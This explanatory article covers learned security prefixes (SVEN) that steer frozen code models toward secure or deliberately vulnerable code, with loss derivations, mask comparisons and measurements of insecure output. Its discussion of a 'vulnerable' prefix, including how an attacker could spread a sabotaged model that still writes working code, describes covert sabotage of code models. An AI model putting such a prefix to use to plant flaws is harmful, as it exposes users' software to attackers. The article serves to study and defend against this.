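# Learned Prefixes and Diff-Masked Losses for Steering Code Models Toward Secure or Vulnerable Code

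## What problem are security prefixes meant to solve?

A language model can write code that does its job but still lets an attacker in. A security prefix is a short sequence of learned vectors that steers the model toward secure code, or toward deliberately vulnerable code, without changing the model's weights. He and Vechev (2023) introduced the technique in *Large Language Models for Code* under the name SVEN. They trained a secure prefix and a vulnerable prefix together on about 800 pairs of programs, each pair showing the same code before and after a security fix. A user places one of the two prefixes before the prompt, and the model completes the program as usual. The models in that work date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones have long since overtaken them, but the problem remains.

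### How a code model writes

A language model for code works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a variable name or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until an end marker comes up or the output reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole program x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

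P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Training adjusts the model's weights so that this product is high for code that people have written. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of P(x), which turns the product into a sum over tokens. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest corrections come from tokens that were given low probability.

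Nearly all such models are Transformers, a neural network design in which a stack of layers processes each token. For every token so far, each layer stores two vectors, a key and a value. When a new token arrives, the layer also computes a query vector for it, compares the query with all the stored keys, and adds up the stored values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. Earlier text can influence later text only through these stored keys and values. If line 2 of a prompt imports a library, the import can affect line 40 because its keys and values are still in memory. This memory is normally empty before the first token, and a prefix fills it in advance with learned keys and values.

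Temperature, T, controls how randomly the model picks each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a program has to open a file whose name a visitor supplied, and the model gives 60% to the token that begins an unsafe call and 40% to the token that begins a safe one. At T = 1 these probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and at T = 0.2 they become 88% and 12%. A low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, whether or not it leads to secure code. He and Vechev found no significant change in how often their unmodified models wrote secure code across temperatures from 0.1 to 0.8, so adjusting the temperature alone does not solve the problem.

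### Naming weaknesses and counting them

Security researchers label weaknesses with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE that gives each type of weakness a number. CWE-89 is SQL injection, where a program pastes a user's text into a database command and the database executes whatever the user typed. CWE-22 is path traversal, where a file name supplied by a user leads outside the folder it should stay in. The catalogue is a tree, with general types above specific ones, so a single mistake can have several numbers. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a C program that asks how many items a shopping list has and reserves memory for that many without checking the answer. This is improper input validation (CWE-20) and, more specifically, memory allocation with an excessive size (CWE-789).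 The program would also accept a negative number, so it has integer wraparound (CWE-190) too.

Nobody can read thousands of generated programs by hand, so researchers use static analysis, which inspects source code without running it. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, lets a user describe a weakness as a query over the code. The query for CWE-476, null pointer dereference, matches every place where the program follows a pointer that may be null. In C, this catches a common mistake with malloc, the function that reserves memory. It returns null when it fails, and programmers sometimes use the result without checking it.

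A CodeQL query finds only what its writer described, and it can miss many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test on code from GitHub's assistant Copilot, in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

For each prompt, He and Vechev sample 25 completions and discard duplicates and programs that do not compile or parse. The security rate is the percentage of the remaining programs in which CodeQL does not find the weakness under test. For example, Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot for up to 25 versions of a web handler that removes an email address from a database, and got 12 distinct, valid programs. Eight allowed SQL injection, which gives a security rate of 4/12, or 33%. The rate does not measure whether the code does what was asked. A program that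 updated the record instead of deleting it could still count as secure, as could one with a different vulnerability.

For function there is a separate measure, pass@k: the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes the unit tests. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model. One generates n programs for a problem, counts the number r that pass every test, and computes

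pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n all fail. With 10 programs of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A benchmark score averages this over all its problems. Drawing only k programs and checking whether any passes would also work, but, as *PythonSaga* (2024) notes, that simpler count has high variance.

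Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes the tests, so varied samples help more when k is large. For one Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. He and Vechev measured security on one set of prompts and pass@k on another, so we cannot tell from their scores how often the same program is both secure and correct. Secure-pass@1 measures this directly, as the chance that a single program passes both kinds of check.

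### How often the code is insecure

A study of Copilot, which in 2021 was new and ran on a descendant of Codex, prompted the work on prefixes. Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 scenarios, small unfinished programs in which a naive completion could contain a weakness, and used Copilot to complete them. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The largest part of the study used 54 scenarios covering 18 of the weaknesses on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous, and 477 of its 1,084 programs (44%) were vulnerable. The rate was 50% for C and 38% for Python. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios.

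They attribute the problem to next-token prediction. A model trained this way produces the most likely continuation of the code it is given, which may not be the best one, and the public code it learned from is full of mistakes. When they asked for C code to list the contents of a user-specified directory, all 21 valid answers let the user run arbitrary commands.

The 40% figure comes from scenarios that the researchers built to make a mistake likely, so it can't be read as a rate for everyday code, where many lines leave no room for such mistakes. The researchers also made choices that lowered the figure, such as counting a program as vulnerable only when it definitely was and checking each scenario for a single weakness. Not every insecure suggestion ends up in a product, either. He and Vechev cite a follow-up user study, from the same researchers, in which programmers with an assistant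 did not produce significantly more security bugs. But Santos de Moura and colleagues cite another user study, in which assisted developers wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. It does seem settled that the problem was not unique to Copilot. He and Vechev measured security rates of around 60% for CodeGen, an openly available family of code models, which is close to Copilot's rate.

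Current models do better, but all of them still write some insecure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models on 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs, using prompts that did not mention security. They ran each program against an input built to trigger the weakness instead of using a static analyser. Among the newest flagship models, the share of single attempts that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's figure had been 30% with GPT-4o. Google's hardly changed over three generations, even though the share of its flagship's programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. More of its programs were both working and secure, but some of the newly working ones were insecure. Rates of log injection and HTTP response splitting stayed near the maximum in almost every model, although both can be fixed in a single step, by stripping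 line breaks from the input.

These percentages count all attempts, working or not, so they are not directly comparable with the 40% for Copilot. Other current measurements vary widely. *SPLASH* (2026) reports that 6–8% of working programs from frontier models are insecure, compared with 24–60% for eleven open models. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the best newly tested model, GPT-5.5, passes 68% of security tasks. Veracode, which sells security testing, reports the least favorable figure of the set. The choice of tasks evidently matters a great deal, and no single rate deserves much trust. In all three sets of measurements, strong models still write insecure code when the prompt does not mention security.

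The old explanation has also held up fairly well. In the tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, 80% of the working Python programs for the tasks on untrusted data were insecure, mostly because the prompt imported an unsafe loader for YAML, a data format, and the models used it. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, the figure was zero. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) also found that every agent it tested on whole C and C++ repositories wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. If context affects a model this strongly, an artificial context might steer it toward secure or vulnerable code.

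### Controlled code generation

He and Vechev gave the task a name, controlled code generation. The model receives a prompt and, in addition, a property c, which is either "sec" (secure) or "vul" (vulnerable). Every factor in the product now depends on c:

P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | x₁, c) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

The model still generates code token by token. The definition also requires the model to keep its ability to write working code, but the formula doesn't include this requirement.

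In one test prompt, the program reads a file name from a web request, and a comment says to read that file from the directory /safe/. A completion that joins the directory and name with Python's os.path.join returns the right file for an ordinary name, but a crafted name can make it return any file on the server. A completion that uses safe_join returns the same file for an ordinary name and raises an error for the crafted one. Setting c to "vul" should make the os.path.join completion more probable, and setting it to "sec" should make the safe_join completion more probable. Under either setting, the program should still return the right file for an ordinary name. The setting only changes the odds, so the model can still produce an insecure program when c is "sec".

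Three older tasks resemble controlled generation but operate on existing code. Vulnerability detection reverses the inputs and outputs of controlled generation, taking a finished program and predicting c. Vulnerability repair turns a program known to be insecure into a secure one, while injection adds a flaw to a program known to be sound. Controlled generation influences code before the programmer receives it. It needs no detector at that point, although its training data and evaluation both depend on someone having already identified vulnerabilities.

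He and Vechev also wanted to avoid the expense of retraining a large model. Even fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt one, changes all its weights, so they looked for a separate module that a user can attach and remove. The module had to learn from little data, because trustworthy examples of vulnerabilities are hard to get. It also had to preserve the model's ability to write working code. Programmers will abandon a hardened model that writes broken code, and an attacker who spreads a sabotaged model needs its output to work or the victim will notice. Preserving this ability is hard because any training that moves probabilities toward secure tokens risks disturbing all the others.

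The module is detachable, but it cannot be used everywhere because attaching a prefix requires access to the model's internals. Andročec (2026) points out in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* that a practitioner who prompts a hosted coding agent does not have this access.

### Where the method came from

The formulation borrows from controlled text generation, which steers properties of prose such as sentiment, topic or toxicity. An early system, CTRL, learned 55 control codes as part of training a 1.63-billion-parameter model from scratch. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) avoided training a new language model by adjusting the internal activations of an existing one, GPT-2, as it generated text. Setting the adjustment strength to zero restored the original model. In a later comparison, the method ran several dozen times slower than plain GPT-2.

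Li and Liang (2021) introduced the prefix module in *Prefix-Tuning*. They froze the language model and trained only a sequence of vectors placed before the input, which later tokens attend to as though they were words. The method trained about 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. It matched fine-tuning at turning data tables into sentences, outperformed it when training examples were few, and did somewhat worse at summarising news articles. However, Li and Liang aimed to teach a model a task, and they trained each prefix separately.

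*Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2022) extended prefix-tuning to steer between opposites. It trained opposing prefixes together, such as one for positive and one for negative sentiment, and added a loss that rewards the matching prefix for making a text likely and penalises the other prefix for doing so. Each prefix learns what to avoid as well as what to produce. Ordinary prefix-tuning already gave some control over sentiment and topic, but it was less effective at removing toxicity, where the model has to avoid particular words in particular contexts. The extra loss was critical for that task. The method still worked with only 24 training examples per attribute. Secure coding seems closer to the toxicity case than the sentiment one, because much of it consists of not making certain calls in certain places.

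These text methods computed their losses over the whole passage, which suits a film review because its tone runs through most of its sentences. A security fix may consist of one added function call in a hundred lines, where the surrounding code was already harmless. He and Vechev therefore apply the security losses only to the tokens that a fix changed, and use a separate penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour on the other tokens.

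## How does a prefix change what a frozen model writes?

He and Vechev's method trains only the two prefixes and leaves the code model's weights frozen. A prefix can therefore affect the output only through the model's attention memory.

### Loading a prefix

The user chooses a property, "sec" or "vul". The software loads the matching prefix, a sequence of N learned vectors, into memory as though the model had already processed N tokens. Each vector has the same shape as the record the model keeps for a real token, which is one key and one value per layer. In a model with 20 layers, each prefix vector consists of 20 keys and 20 values. The model then reads the prompt and generates tokens one at a time as usual.

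The prefix stays in memory, unchanged, for the whole program, so the 400th token can attend to it as directly as the first. The model also processes the prompt with the prefix already in place, which helps a little. Li and Liang tested this by putting their learned vectors between the input and the output, where they can affect only the output. The best BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, fell from 69.7 to 67.9 on a task that turns restaurant data into sentences.

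Only one prefix is in memory at a time, so someone who wants only secure code can delete the prefix that steers the model toward vulnerable code. Unloading the prefix restores the original model exactly.

### Inside an attention head

Each layer has several attention heads, which compare queries with keys separately and in parallel. Without a prefix, a head gives each earlier token a score s = exp(q·k/√d), where q is the current query, k is that token's key and d is the length of the key. The head's output is the average of the stored values v, weighted by these scores. A prefix adds N more keys and values to the same average:

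output = (Σ s·v over the text + Σ s·v over the prefix) / (S_text + S_prefix)

Here S_text and S_prefix are the sums of the scores over the text and over the prefix. He, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, rearranged this into a weighted mix of two readings:

output = (1 − λ) × (average value over the text) + λ × (average value over the prefix)

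λ = S_prefix / (S_prefix + S_text)

The average over the text is what the head would produce without a prefix, given the same inputs. The average over the prefix depends only on the current query and the learned vectors.

Suppose an attention head gives two earlier tokens scores of 3 and 1 after exponentiation, so they get 75% and 25% of the weight. Adding one prefix vector with a score of 4 gives the prefix half the weight (λ = 0.5) and reduces the tokens' shares to 37.5% and 12.5%. The head's output is then halfway between its old output and the value stored in the prefix. Later layers turn this shifted output into next-token probabilities. If training has produced a useful shift, safe_join becomes more likely than os.path.join in a program that opens a file for a visitor.

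Since λ depends on the query, the same prefix can have a strong effect at one token and a weak one at another. In principle, its keys could match the queries near a database call and few others. But the prefix vectors are the same for every prompt, whether the program is C code that handles pointers or Python code that builds a web page. He and Vechev list this as a limitation and suggest that a prompt-dependent prefix could be more expressive and accurate.

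### Size and training cost

A prefix vector holds a key and a value for every layer, and each of these is as long as the model is wide. One prefix therefore has 2 × layers × width × N parameters. The smallest CodeGen model has 20 layers with 16 heads of 64 dimensions each, according to Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeGen*, so its width is 1,024. He and Vechev use N = 5 for this model, which gives

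2 × 20 × 1,024 × 5 = 204,800

parameters per prefix. At two bytes per number, that is a file of about 0.4 megabytes. The two prefixes together have 409,600 parameters, or about 0.117% of 350 million. He and Vechev report 0.115%, and the small difference is what one would expect if "350M" is a rounded name for a model of about 356 million parameters.

The same formula gives 1,310,720 parameters per prefix for the 2.7B model, which has 32 layers and a width of 2,560, and 3,244,032 for the 6.1B model, which has 33 layers and a width of 4,096. The 6.1B model's two prefixes together equal 0.106% of its nominal size, more than the reported 0.092%. The model probably has more than 6.1 billion parameters, since 33 standard Transformer layers of that width alone hold about 6.6 billion.

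He and Vechev trained prefixes for five models, including two from outside the CodeGen family, InCoder and SantaCoder:

| Model | Prefix length N | Size relative to model | Training time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 5 | 0.115% | 0.5 hours | under 40 GB |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 8 | 0.094% | 1 hour | under 40 GB |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 12 | 0.092% | 2.5 hours | under 80 GB |
| InCoder (6.7B) | 15 | 0.118% | 2 hours | under 80 GB |
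| SantaCoder (1.3B) | 8 | 0.120% | 0.5 hours | under 40 GB |

The prefix lengths differ because He and Vechev, following Li and Liang, aimed to give each prefix about 0.1% as many parameters as its model. Li and Liang's results improved up to a length of 10 for turning tables into sentences and 200 for summarising news. Longer prefixes fitted the training data more closely but did slightly worse on new examples.

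The memory figures look large for such small prefixes because training still has to run the whole frozen model and carry the error signal back through its layers to reach the prefix. Training a prefix takes only a few hours on Nvidia A100 or H100 GPUs, whereas the original training of such models takes GPU clusters days to months. Li and Liang found that training the vectors directly was unstable, so they produced them with an auxiliary network and discarded it afterwards. He and Vechev train the vectors directly, without an auxiliary network.

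In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary prefix slowed text generation by only 2–3% in two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

### Why vectors can do more than words

A programmer could ask for secure code in a comment at the top of the file. The comment would also add keys and values to the attention memory, but only ones that the model computes from real words. Soft prompts are less restricted because they replace the input vectors of some words with learned ones, and the model computes the keys and values of every layer from those. A prefix sets the keys and values of every layer directly.

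A soft prompt can reproduce the effect of any text prompt, because one can set its vectors to those of the actual words. A prefix can reproduce the effect of any soft prompt. One runs the soft prompt through the model, records the keys and values at each layer, and loads them as a prefix. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that the two have the same effect. At the first layer, each token of the real text has the same query and the same set of keys and values in both cases, so the outputs agree. Those outputs feed the second layer, so the same argument applies there and at every later layer. The software must number the positions of the real text the same way in both cases, because the model also uses positions. Some prefixes have effects that no soft prompt can reproduce, and some soft prompts have effects that no text can.

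Experiments show this extra freedom. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prompted the language model LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single learned vector instead, a non-exhaustive search found 46,812 different ten-token completions. In Li and Liang's comparison on the restaurant task, the best soft prompt scored 62.2 and the full prefix scored 69.7. Vectors are also easier to optimise than words, because training can change a number by a tiny amount and check whether the loss falls, while a word can only be replaced with another word.

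He and Vechev tested two text-based alternatives on CodeGen-2.7B. The first put the comment "The following code is secure" or "The following code is vulnerable" before the prompt, which gave no control over security. The second fine-tuned the entire model on their training set with these comments in place. It gave no control over security either, and the model completely lost its ability to write working code.

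The failure of the plain comments is not very surprising. CodeGen learned to continue text rather than follow instructions, and programmers rarely label their code as vulnerable, so the comments probably did little to help the model predict what came next. He and Vechev tried only one wording for each property, and the result may not hold for models trained to follow instructions. The fine-tuning test is harder to interpret. It replaced vectors with words but also let about 1,400 training programs change 2.7 billion weights, so the words may not be why this alternative failed.

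### What a prefix cannot teach

In the example with scores of 3 and 1, the prefix took half the weight, but the first token still got three times as much as the second. Petrov and colleagues show that, within a single layer, a prefix always scales down the attention on all the text tokens by the same factor, so it cannot change which of them a head attends to most. It can only add a shift to the head's output, and with N = 5 that shift is always a weighted average of the same five value vectors. Full fine-tuning does not have this restriction because it can change how the model computes queries, keys and values.

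Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small Transformers. They trained a one-layer, one-head model to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a one-vector prefix scored 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could reverse that.

Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the skill. Another small model was trained on four tasks in equal shares (sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit). It got each one right about a quarter of the time because the input didn't indicate which task to do. With a prefix trained for one of the tasks, accuracy on that task rose to between 90% and 98%, and accuracy on the others fell to almost zero. The prefix had shifted the attention output to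 select one of the answers the model could already produce.

Prefixes could also combine skills to some extent. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a ten-vector prefix reached 93% on sorting the digits and then adding one, which the model had never done as a single task. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which needs a skill that none of the four tasks involves.

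Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a prior learned from its training data and updates it on the evidence in its context. A prompt or prefix is part of that evidence. For some target tasks, no prompt or prefix is enough, and only changing the weights will work.

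Secure coding seems to be a favourable case. CodeGen's security rate is already around 60% without a prefix, so for many prompts the model already knows the secure completion and sometimes produces it. The prefix has to make that completion more likely, much as in the four-task experiment. This account fits one of He and Vechev's examples, in which the secure prefix made the model more likely to call yaml.safe_load, Python's safe YAML loader, although the prefix's training set contains no call to that function. He and Vechev think the prefix picked up on other functions in the training set whose names begin with "safe_". The model must have learned yaml.safe_load itself in its original training. By the same reasoning, a prefix is unlikely to teach a model a security library that it has never seen.

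### Why prefixes do worse on newer models

Prefix-tuning matched full fine-tuning on some tasks in 2021, but it has done much worse on later models. Wang and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights, on LLaMA2-7B-Chat from 2023 and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 2024. They trained on one example per class and averaged the accuracy over five runs. On a test of understanding dates, LLaMA2 scored 21.3% with a 32-vector prefix and 67.4% with LoRA. On labelling emotions in online comments, it scored 5.6% with the prefix and 36.2% with LoRA. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5, which scored 52.0% with the prefix and 61.4% with LoRA on dates, and 21.2% and 26.8% on emotions.

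They doubt that the fixed attention pattern explains this. The limit holds exactly only if the inputs to a layer stay the same. In a deep model, the shift from the first layer changes the inputs to the second, which changes that layer's queries and keys. Wang and colleagues plotted the attention between real tokens in the last layer of LLaMA2 and found that the prefix had changed it considerably. They looked at only one example from each of two datasets, but the finding is plausible. Petrov and colleagues had themselves shown that a prefix can alter attention in the next layer, though in a more limited way than full fine-tuning can.

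Wang and colleagues blame λ instead. The prefix and the text share a fixed total of attention, so more for one means less for the other. A long prefix can leave too little attention for the input. With 16 prefix vectors, the internal activations of Qwen2.5 had a similarity of 0.88 to those of the original model, where 1 means identical. With 64 vectors the similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.998 for LoRA. A long input weakens the effect of the prefix.

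Dilution is the more relevant concern for SVEN, whose prefixes have only 5 to 15 vectors. If every key matched the query equally well, five prefix vectors would get 4.8% of the attention alongside 100 tokens of text and 0.25% alongside 2,000. Training can make the prefix keys match much better than average, so the real share could be far higher. Wang and colleagues derive the dilution effect from the formula but do not measure it on long inputs. He and Vechev's security prompts are mostly a few lines long, so their results do not establish how well a prefix works in a large file.

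Wang and colleagues propose taking the prefix out of the shared average. Their method leaves the head's output from the text at full strength and adds a separate learned term, φ(q)M, where M is a trainable matrix and φ is a simple fixed function of the query. With this method, LLaMA2 scored 71.2% on dates and 45.2% on emotions, better than with LoRA. They call it a proof of concept, and they tested it on classification, chat and mathematics but not on secure coding.

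## Which tokens teach the prefix about security?

He and Vechev apply the security losses only to the tokens that a fix changed. They assume that those tokens determine whether a program is secure and that the rest of the code is neutral. If training treated every token alike, a prefix would use much of its small capacity to learn the variable names and formatting in the training code.

A diff mask leaves very few tokens to train on. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) found that changes make up only a modest part of a patch's length, with context lines, file headers and syntax filling much of the rest. Whole functions are longer still. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026) trains models to revise vulnerable code while writing it, and the functions in the stricter of its two training sets average 1,018 tokens. A fix that adds ten tokens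 to such a function changes about 1% of it.

### One fix under three masks

One of SVEN's training pairs is a three-line Python function that prepares a user's text for a web page. The first line names the function. The last line converts the text to HTML with a function called markdown and returns the result. Only the middle line differs between the two versions. In the vulnerable version it reads

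`content = await self.content`

and in the secure version it reads

`content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)`

The text may contain an attacker's script. In the vulnerable version, the script runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page, which is cross-site scripting (CWE-79). The escape function replaces characters such as < with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text, so the browser shows the script's source instead of running it.

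A diff mask has a one for every token that the fix changed and a zero for every other token. The number of ones depends on how finely one compares the two versions. A program-level mask puts a one on every token and so makes no distinction at all. A line-level mask marks every token on a line that the fix touched. A character-level mask marks only the tokens whose characters the fix inserted or deleted. For the middle line of the secure version, counting each word and symbol as one token, the line and character masks look like this (a real tokenizer would split the code slightly differently):

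| Token | content | = | markupsafe | . | escape | ( | await | self | . | content | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Character mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The character mask for the secure program marks the call to escape and its closing bracket, which is exactly what the programmer typed. All six tokens in the middle line of the vulnerable version reappear in the secure version. The programmer deleted nothing, so the character mask for the vulnerable program is all zeros.

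An empty mask does more harm than it might seem to. The vulnerable prefix learns from this program only through its marked tokens, and there are none. Worse, the KL penalty applies to every token with a zero, so it would hold the vulnerable prefix to the original model's behaviour on the very line that contains the flaw. He and Vechev avoid this with a mixed strategy, using character masks for secure programs and line masks for vulnerable ones. These are the numbers of marked tokens in the whole function under each choice:

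| Mask | Secure version (27 tokens) | Vulnerable version (22 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 27 | 22 |
| Line | 11 | 6 |
| Character | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 5 | 6 |

The mixed strategy gives each prefix a training signal from this pair, but not from every pair whose fix only adds code. Suppose a C program uses the result of malloc without checking it, and the fix inserts a new line that tests for null. No existing line has changed, so both the line mask and the character mask for the vulnerable version are empty. The same happens when a fix inserts a bounds check on its own line. For these pairs, the vulnerable prefix has to learn about the flaw from the secure program, through the contrastive loss described below.

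Fixes that add code are awkward for other methods too. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) works with models that fill in blanks throughout a program instead of writing it from left to right. If the draft contains an unsafe call, the method blanks out the call and has the model refill it. If the draft lacks a check, there is nothing to blank out, so the method inserts new blanks, typically just before the dangerous operation or just after a relevant assignment. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it grades repairs. It gives credit only if the insecure pattern is gone and the expected defence is present, because a model can delete a dangerous call without adding a safe replacement, and a scanner that searches for known bad patterns would pass the result.

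### The masked likelihood loss

During training, the model reads a real program with one of the prefixes in memory, and at every position it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Let c be the property of the program, "sec" or "vul", and let mₜ be the mask value of token xₜ. The masked likelihood loss is

L_LM = − Σₜ mₜ × log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, c)

The masked loss is the usual training loss with each unmarked token's term multiplied by zero. The model still reads the unmarked tokens as context, so it can learn to call `escape` in a function that builds a web page but not in one that adds up prices.

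In the example, this loss falls when the secure prefix makes the five tokens of the escape call more likely, and when the vulnerable prefix makes the six tokens of the unescaped line more likely. But each term involves only one prefix, so L_LM on the secure program stays just as low if the vulnerable prefix also makes the escape call likely.

### The contrastive loss

The contrastive loss compares the two prefixes on the same token. Writing ¬c for the opposite property, it is

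L_CT = − Σₜ mₜ × log [ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, c) / ( P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, c) + P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, ¬c) ) ]

The contrastive loss requires running the model on each program twice, once with each prefix, and the resulting update changes both prefixes. For the secure program, the update raises the probability of the escape call under the secure prefix and lowers it under the vulnerable one. For the vulnerable program, it raises the probability of the unescaped code under the vulnerable prefix and lowers it under the secure one.

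Suppose a fair coin toss chooses the prefix and the model then writes one token. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the probability that the matching prefix was in use, given that token. The loss is low when the token makes the matching prefix much more likely than the other.

Call the probability under the matching prefix p and the one under the opposite prefix q. For a single marked token,

−log( p / (p + q) ) = log(1 + q/p) = log(1 + e^(−d)), where d = log p − log q

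The last expression is the logistic loss that logistic regression uses to train a two-way classifier, with d, the difference between the two log-probabilities, in place of the classifier's score. When the two prefixes give equal probabilities, d is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. As d grows, the loss approaches zero. The loss depends only on the ratio of p to q, so multiplying both probabilities by ten doesn't change it.

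Qian and colleagues had trained opposing prefixes against each other for ordinary prose, but they compared the probabilities of whole texts. If whole programs were compared this way, a few distinctive tokens anywhere could make d large and bring the loss close to zero, even if the two prefixes gave identical probabilities at the flaw. SVEN applies a separate logistic loss to each marked token, so a large difference at one token can't make up for the lack of one at another.

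### One token, worked through

Suppose the token "markupsafe", which comes right after "content =" in the secure version, has a probability of 0.05 under both prefixes early in training. After training, it has 0.60 under the secure prefix and 0.02 under the vulnerable one. The table gives both losses, using natural logarithms. The last column adds them with He and Vechev's weights, 1 for the masked likelihood loss and 4 for the contrastive loss. It leaves out the KL penalty, which does not apply to marked tokens.

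| p (secure prefix) | q (vulnerable prefix) | Masked likelihood loss | Contrastive loss | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.693 | 5.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.033 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 6.91 | 0.010 | 6.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.693 | 3.28 |

Both losses fall from the first row to the second. The token becomes 12 times as likely under the secure prefix, and the ratio of its probabilities under the two prefixes rises from 1 to 30.

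The third row shows why the contrastive loss is not enough on its own. The token is 100 times as likely under the secure prefix as under the vulnerable one, so the contrastive loss is almost zero. But even with the secure prefix, the model would write the token only once in a thousand attempts. The masked likelihood loss is 6.91 here, so training continues to raise p. The fourth row has the opposite problem. The secure call is likely, but equally likely under both prefixes. The masked likelihood loss is as low as in the second row, and only the contrastive loss penalizes the prefixes' lack of effect.

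The contrastive loss has the most influence early in training, while the prefixes are still alike, and its influence fades as they separate. A small increase in log p always lowers the masked likelihood loss by the same amount. It lowers the contrastive loss by a fraction q/(p + q) of that amount. This fraction is a half in the first row, about 3% in the second and 1% in the third. With its weight of 4, the contrastive loss therefore has twice the effect of the masked likelihood loss when the prefixes agree, but only about 4% of its effect in the third row.

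Some marked tokens matter more than others. After "content =", the choice between "markupsafe" and "await" decides whether the text gets escaped. Once the model has written "markupsafe" and the dot, "escape" is likely under almost any prefix. The contrastive loss still lowers the probability of "escape" under the vulnerable prefix, although the outcome is mostly settled by then. A diff doesn't show which of its tokens was decisive.

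### Comparing the masks

He and Vechev compared the masks by training prefixes for CodeGen-2.7B with each one. Prefixes trained without separating changed from unchanged regions did worst, and those trained with the mixed strategy did best. In an earlier draft, which called the method svGen, they ran a similar comparison on CodeGen-350M with a different selection of training programs. The program, line and character masks all gave weaker results than the mixture, and removing the contrastive loss also made the results worse.

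The loss formulas suggest why. The two versions of a program are identical up to the point where a fix begins. If both masks mark a token in this shared stretch, the contrastive loss favours a higher probability for that token under the secure prefix when training on the secure program, and under the vulnerable prefix when training on the vulnerable program. These effects oppose each other, so training can at best make the two probabilities equal, which leaves a loss of 0.693 on each side. With program masks, this happens at every token before the fix, and the masked likelihood loss trains both prefixes to imitate the whole function. Line masks limit the problem to the changed line, where "content" and "=" come before the two versions diverge. Character masks avoid the problem but leave some vulnerable programs with no marked tokens.

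Even the mixed strategy has a small drawback of this kind. It marks "content" and "=" in the vulnerable version, so training rewards the vulnerable prefix for making two harmless tokens more likely. Meanwhile, the KL penalty keeps the secure prefix close to the original model at the same two tokens in the secure version. This drawback seems acceptable, since the vulnerable side would otherwise have no training signal.

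It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from marking the right tokens. The KL penalty applies only where the mask is zero, and a program mask has no zeros, so using one also removes the penalty. The worst result in the comparison may therefore be due as much to the missing penalty as to the unfocused security losses. A useful control would have been a mask with as many ones as a diff-based mask but in random places, which would have kept most of the penalty while removing the information about where the fix was.

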